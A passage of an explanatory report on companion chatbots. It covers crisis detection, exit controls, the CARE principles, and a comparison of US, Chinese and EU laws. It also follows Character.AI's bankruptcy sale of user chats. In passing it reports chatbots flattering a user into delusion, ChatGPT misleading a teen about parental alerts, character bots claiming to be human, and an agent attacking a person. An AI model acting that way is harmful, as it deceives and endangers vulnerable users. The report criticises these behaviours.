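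Adler also wants support staff who can recognise a crisis. Brooks wrote to OpenAI several times, with excerpts, and kept getting generic replies. Adler accepts that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that answering them properly would be expensive. But people who write in to report psychological harm have already identified what a detector is meant to find, so reading their messages is a good use of reviewers' time.

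Another recommendation is to have existing detectors, such as those that flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, trigger some action. Moore and colleagues also suggest adding detection filters to models, though Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* reports that they see privacy as a possible obstacle. A filter that checks only the bot's messages for flattery would be less intrusive than one that diagnoses the user.

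Nolan reports that Adler wants chatbots to gently nudge users to end long chats and start new ones. Gemini's rejection of Brooks's theory in a new conversation supports this. But with memory on, the new chat may begin with a note that the user has made a historic discovery. The nudge would work better if the new chat left out ordinary memories but kept any safety warning. Adler also recommends that chatbots ask fewer follow-up questions. Common Sense Media's results show that this could cause harm, so an operator should cut the questions that prolong a chat but keep those that check whether someone is safe.

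### The CARE principles

CARE is a set of four design principles from *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), which analysed 318 posts by teenagers about relying too much on Character.AI.

Comprehensive Needs means planning for the needs people bring to a bot, including grief or the lack of a parent, even if the company sells the bot as entertainment. Attachment-awareness means expecting some users to become attached and not assuming that they have other people to turn to. A stock reply that the bot is only a program could make such a user feel more alone. Respectful Empathy means being warm without pretending to be human. In the paper's example, a bot encourages a user by pointing out that they kept working on an assignment when it was difficult, and makes no claim about its own feelings. Ease of Exit means helping people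 leave when they want to, with natural stopping points and a way to save a conversation.

The last principle has the most support in the posts. In 36 of them, teenagers asked how to quit, and in 18 they described using the app less once they had more contact with people. In another 17, they said they had stopped because new filters made the characters dull. The paper describes such restrictions as crude because they leave the underlying need unmet. That criticism is fair, but a duller app may still have been a relief to a teenager who used it ten hours a day.

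Namvarpour and colleagues turn the Ease of Exit principle into specific controls. A pause would stop new conversations and outside actions without deleting anything, a reset would clear chosen parts of the shared history, and a move to another model would carry over only the memories the user picks. They also apply it to personality, so that a companion never acts jealous or hurt when someone leaves.

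CARE is a reasoned proposal, and no trial has compared a chatbot built on it with an ordinary one. Its principles can also conflict. The paper cites research in which users felt valued when a chatbot remembered a health complaint and asked about it later, but such follow-ups also make the chatbot harder to stop using.

### Controls for community bots

In a community, the controls have to protect people who never chose to use the bot. Discord's permissions are the best way to confine the bot to chosen channels, but confinement makes it somewhat less useful to the community. A bot that can read only the gaming channel can't detect an alarming message that a member posts elsewhere.

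Logs could reveal a bot's hidden reading and note-taking by listing which channels it read, what it saved and why it posted. A log open to everyone would expose the notes about each person, so members should see only the notes about themselves, while moderators see the bot's actions and permissions.

A member opt-out makes the software discard a person's messages before they reach the model or the memory. Opting out should be as easy as typing a command, and it should be private, since a public list of people who opted out would lead others to ask why. Other members can still quote or discuss that person, so opting out reduces what the bot knows about them but doesn't eliminate it.

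An off switch lets a moderator stop the bot's reading, posting and timers at once. It must not depend on the bot's operator, who may be slow or unwilling to act. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun kept it running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh. Any one moderator should be able to turn a bot off, but turning it back on should require at least two, because one moderator on the gay gamers' server overrode a vote.

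Some of these safeguards exist in hobbyist software. Padget (2026) describes Discord Daemon-Bridge, which turns Discord from a chat window into a shared space for several bots. It has scheduled prompts that a bot can leave unanswered, an "ask-only" mode, and buttons to undo an action or snooze a bot. Padget is describing his own tool and reports no tests, but his account shows that one programmer can build such controls.

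### When safeguards conflict

Letting users delete what a chatbot remembers protects their privacy, but it can also erase warning signs. A Common Sense Media tester posing as a 13-year-old told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media argues that a request like this should itself count as a safety event.

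Refusing to delete anything would also be wrong, because people do joke, and someone who has recovered should not have to live with a permanent record of their worst week. The fairest compromise is probably to delete the ordinary memory and keep a short safety note for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, without using it for personalisation or advertising. The bot must tell the user that the note exists and when it will be deleted. Some people will then regret having spoken, which is a real drawback, but a secret note would damage trust more once they found out.

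Monitoring can save a life, but it can also stop people from confiding in the bot. Suppose 100 teenagers in danger would each tell an unmonitored bot. If the prospect of an alert keeps 40 of them quiet, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 54 of the remaining 60. Those 54 may get help from an adult, while the 40 who kept quiet don't even get the bot's advice. Monitoring could be worthwhile if alerts arrive and parents respond well. If alerts rarely arrive, as in Common Sense Media's tests, teenagers who know about the monitoring may keep quiet and gain almost nothing from it.

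Hiding the monitoring doesn't solve this problem. In one test, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were possible. The teenager might disclose more after such a promise, but an alert would give them good reason never to do so again. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is better because it warns the user first. For most dangers short of an immediate threat to life, a bot could go further and let the user make the call themselves, with a human reviewer checking whether the danger has passed.

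A chatbot is hardest to withdraw when it is harming a user who depends on it. After Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, many teenagers were confused and distressed, and experts warned that losing access suddenly could hurt those who had relied on the bots every day. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* recommends gradual, user-led exits, partly because video game players feel less frustrated when they can save their progress before stopping. The video game finding is weak evidence about losing a companion, and some dependent users would never choose to leave.

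How quickly a company withdraws a chatbot should depend on how dangerous the bot is. A company closing a harmless companion bot can give months of notice, let users export their chats and reduce the bot's availability in steps. If a bot has begun to encourage self-harm, the company should stop it the same day, because phasing it out would expose users to weeks of further encouragement. The company can still leave saved conversations readable, explain in plain words what has happened, and have a person contact the users most at risk according to its records.

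## Legal duties, and who inherits the stored conversations

Operators adopt most of these safeguards by choice. The companion-bot laws in force in December 2026 mainly require operators to tell users that the bot is not human and to respond when someone mentions suicide. They contain much less about what a bot may remember or when it may message users first. They also do not settle what happens to years of private conversations when the company holding them runs out of money. A Delaware court is now deciding that question for Character.AI.

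### California and New York

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a "companion chatbot" available to users in the state. The law defines this as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, video-game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

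An operator must disclose that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. That standard is least useful to people with cognitive impairments. Bue, who was waiting for a dementia screening, believed Big sis Billie was human, but a court would ask whether a reasonable person would have believed it.

The duties are stricter for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must always tell them that they are talking to AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the bot telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI "knew" the age of Common Sense Media's testers, who said they were 13 on accounts registered to adults, and about whether several chats in a row are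 one continuing interaction.

Operators may not run the bot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

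An earlier version of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop bots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, so the final version has no rule on re-engagement messages.

New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a human relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. A system needs all three features to qualify, so a bot that remembers years of confidences but never asks about feelings would probably not be covered. The law doesn't limit how much information covered products may store or how often they may ask these questions.

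Covered operators must tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the person to a crisis service. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Washington State's HB 2225, passed in March 2026, goes further in regulating chatbots' contact with minors. From 1 January 2027, it restricts manipulative techniques such as prompting a child to return for companionship, or having a bot act lonely or hurt when the child wants to leave.

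### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator issued a draft in December 2025 of the rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It barred operators from designing these services to replace social contact or induce dependence, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Operators had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly expressed an intention to kill themselves, a person had to take over the conversation from the chatbot and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

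The draft also covered memory. Users could delete their conversations, and the operator needed consent to pass them to a third party and separate consent to train models on them. The draft addressed the three capabilities much more fully than either American law does. It also has drawbacks, as the users who lost companions on Doubao and Qwen found.

The European Union has no law specifically for companion bots. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit someone's age, disability or social situation, if this distorts people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Messages that plead with isolated pensioners to come back might break this rule, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely. Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless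 it is obvious.

The GDPR has more rules that apply to a chatbot's memory. People can obtain and correct the data a company holds about them, and in many cases have it erased. A company generally needs explicit consent to store health information. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million under the GDPR because the company had no valid legal basis for its use of data and no effective age check.

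| | California | New York | China (2025 draft) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | At the start and every three hours | Clear notice, repeated if the user seems dependent | Unless obvious |
| Breaks | Every three hours for known minors | None | After two hours | None |
| Suicide risk | Referral to a crisis service | Detection and referral | Human takeover and a call to a contact | No specific duty |
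| Memory | No limit | No limit | Deletion; consent for sharing and training | Access, correction and erasure |
| Unprompted messages | No rule | No limit | No design for dependence | Only if manipulative and likely to do serious harm |
| Who enforces | Injured users | Attorney general | Regulators | Regulators |

All four laws require disclosure, but this duty may achieve the least, because a character can still contradict the notice. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Phillips describes asking several companion bots in November 2026 whether they were human. Pi answered that it was an AI. An Oscar Wilde character on Character.ai said it was "quite human", and a bot on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". The behaviour that misled Bue was therefore still easy to find, although these answers aren't evidence that anyone broke the laws above, because Phillips works in England.

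### Assistants and hobbyist bots

Whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on each law's wording. New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI has a fair argument that Dots falls outside the law, and Meta could argue the same for Muse. The exemption in California's SB 243 is narrower because it covers only bots that people use solely for such purposes. Many people talk to ChatGPT about their marriages, and with memory it can sustain a relationship with them for years, so on a plain reading SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT.

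California's law has no minimum size either. A hobbyist who runs a chatbot for 40 friends on Discord could in theory have to publish a suicide protocol, though enforcement seems unlikely. The law would not cover a bot that only removes spam. The AI Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which would cover many hobbyists.

The companion laws also don't cover most of what can go wrong in a community, because they concern a bot's relationship with its user. They don't regulate a bot that reads channel messages from people who never spoke to it, or one that publicly hints at what Dan said in private. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh wouldn't count as a companion bot under any of these laws, because it didn't offer companionship to anyone.

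### What the FTC asked

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion bots. The agency can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The first question on its published list was how the companies make money from user engagement. It also asked how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and how they use or share what people tell the bots.

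The engagement question is useful because a message's wording may not reveal its purpose, while internal documents can, as they did for Meta's Project Omni. But the orders only request information and don't limit what messages any company may send.

State attorneys general have gone to court instead. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of subjecting residents to an "uncontrolled experiment", and California made a similar allegation when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to Phillips. Character.AI's bankruptcy may affect what the states can obtain from the company.

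### Character.AI files for bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating, as KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports.

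Disney had already offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology. The offer did not include the chats, so they would go to whoever bought the app.

The states reacted within two days. On 14 October, 39 of them and the District of Columbia warned the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the best-known figure in the case, more than 21.6 million US accounts in the company's own records, to this notice, which cites Kentucky's complaint. Fewer people use the service, about 12 million a month worldwide according to the US Trustee, the Justice Department's overseer of bankruptcy cases.

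### The argument over the privacy policy

On 27 October the US Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who tells the court what data a company can sell and on what terms. The company maintained that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

The company is right that its policy says personal information may pass to a new owner if the business is sold, and many other companies have a similar clause. But the policy also says "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A lawyer can reconcile the two statements by reading the promise as covering the sale of data by itself and the clause as covering the sale of the whole business. A teenager confiding in a "therapist" character is much less likely to have understood this distinction.

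Under American bankruptcy law, the privacy policy that counts is the one in force on the day a company files. If that policy forbids the transfer of personal information, the court can still approve a sale that departs from it, but only after an ombudsman has been appointed and if nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws. Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July 2026, while it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee therefore wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes, Smalley reports. Someone who told a character about an eating disorder in 2024 did so under an earlier version of the policy.

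At a hearing on 30 October, the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not order one. He also indicated that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed the contract that a buyer of the app would sign. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page contract contained none of the nine conditions on data and safety that the states had set. The US Trustee appointed an ombudsman, Lucy L. Thomson, on 18 November. Her report is not public, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Character.AI pleite*.

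### A bidder created the day before

The company's choice of opening bidder made the dispute worse. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI named it as the bidder whose offer others would have to beat. The LLC offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) reports that the offer depended on a court order transferring the chats without asking users again, and that the privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed.

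Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale in a filing dated 20 November on the court's docket, and Texas objected separately. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the sale included account details and chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some chats contained sexual conversations with children, and others were about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The sale also included internet addresses and the company's risk scores for flagged users.

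The attorneys general objected to the terms as much as to the sale. Under the proposed contract, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could pass the chats to someone else without telling users or the court. The contract named no parent company or investors, and the only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. A later notice to the court listed the buyer's owner as a fund called Octave Fund I, but that reveals little about what the fund plans to do with the conversations.

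They asked the court to reject the terms, leave children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, and attach conditions that protect users. Jones notes that the filing also asks the court to exclude models trained on such data.

### The December auction

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, $24.7 million of it in cash, according to The News International. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings will get the app if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

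When the company announced the auction result, it said the sale will now exclude the accounts of users under 18 and the data associated with them, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This meets one of the states' main demands, but how well it works depends on how the company identifies minors. If it relies on the birthdates users entered, the sale would include the chats of children who claimed to be adults.

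The announcement also denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running, and that the data moves with it so people can keep their characters and chat histories. This is a stronger argument than the one from the privacy policy. An adult who has talked to the same character for three years may badly want it to still be there in January, and deleting every chat would cause the kind of loss that users in China described. But that wish is a reason to ask people whether they want their chats transferred, and it doesn't justify letting the buyer use the chats for other purposes.

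The announcement says Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform, but does not say whether the contract now requires this.

Judge Shannon has scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. As of 5 December the court had approved neither sale, and it could still attach conditions. The company expects to close both sales around the end of December if the court approves them.

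### What a new owner receives

The case shows a risk in confiding in a bot out of trust in the company that runs it. Long-term memory keeps what the user said after the reason for that trust has gone, and a new owner can read it with different aims. Suppose a man told a companion chatbot in 2024 that he drinks when he is lonely, usually on Sundays. An operator that wanted to help him could use the note to suggest ringing a friend, while one that had just spent $24.7 million and needed the money back could use the same note to choose when to send him a re-engagement message.

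Safety records carry the same risk. Character.AI presumably kept its scores so that it could respond to users in danger, and a buyer who kept the safety team would need them. Any other buyer would get a list of people in distress. The crisis detectors and safety notes described earlier create this risk, which is a good reason to delete such notes soon. Cornelißen makes the general point that nobody can sell data a company hasn't stored.

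Deleting the chats may not be enough, because Character.AI also trained models on users' conversations. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training data, and that the FTC has dealt with this before. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. It had earlier imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum. Destroying Character.AI's models would also take the characters away from adults, unless the company could show which models were trained on which data. The company has told its proposed buyer that it kept records of this, which would be worth checking before the sale because a court can't easily undo a transfer.

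Another court faced similar questions in 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt with about 13 million customers. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri allowed the sale in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), after considering an ombudsman's recommendations, the company's privacy policy and state limits on transferring genetic data. But customers in that case knew their data would go to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, which had promised to keep the existing privacy policies.

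Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a remark quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. This is somewhat too strong, since minors' accounts were excluded from the deal after the objections, and perhaps because of them. Her description is closer to the truth for adults, whose protection depends on what the judge writes into the order. German regulators are stricter about ordinary business sales, allowing health data to pass to a buyer only with the person's explicit consent, but their decision doesn't specifically address insolvency.

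Requiring consent would suit companion bots fairly well. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before a company sells their data. The app could ask each adult at their next login whether to move their characters and chats to the new owner, and after a few months delete the data of anyone who hadn't agreed. People who value a companion would probably say yes. The new owner would not get the conversations of people who had died or forgotten the account by default. The buyer would get fewer records and might pay less for them, which is one reason a bankrupt company has little incentive to propose this.
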